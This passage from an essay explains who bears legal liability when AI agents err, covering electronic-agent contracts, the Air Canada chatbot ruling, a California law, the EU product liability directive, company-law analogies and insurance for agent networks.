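The law deals most easily with one agent that acts for one person. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that nearly every American state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human has seen the terms. A woman whose agent sold her bicycle too cheaply would therefore struggle to cancel the sale on the grounds that she hadn't approved the price. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A California law in force since January 2026 prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

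A 2024 European Union directive treats software as a product, so people can claim compensation from the manufacturer if a defect injures them or damages their property. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as a bad bargain, which are the most likely kind when a proxy shops or negotiates for someone.

These rules keep some person or company answerable, but they don't settle how to divide the blame. If an assistant buys the wrong flight, the fault might lie with its owner's instructions, the assistant's software, the underlying model or a misleading message from the seller's agent. It may also be hard to establish which agent acted, because owners can copy, delete and restart agents, and an agent can create others to do part of its work. *How to Count AIs* takes its title from this problem.

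Tomašev and colleagues look to company law for a way to handle harm caused by a group of agents, since it can hold a firm liable without deciding which employee was at fault. The comparison works for a stable group with a registered name and money to pay damages, but less well for four separately owned agents that cooperate on a financial report for ten minutes and never deal with each other again. If an error in the report costs the client a million dollars, there is no firm to sue, and each owner can blame somebody else's agent.

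Compulsory insurance could pay the client without waiting for that argument to end. Insurers could also charge more for risky agents and keep the worst off the market by refusing to cover them. But insurers set prices from records of past losses, and they would have few such records for a new kind of network. They also rely on most customers not claiming at the same time, and a flaw in one widely used model could affect millions of agents on the same day.
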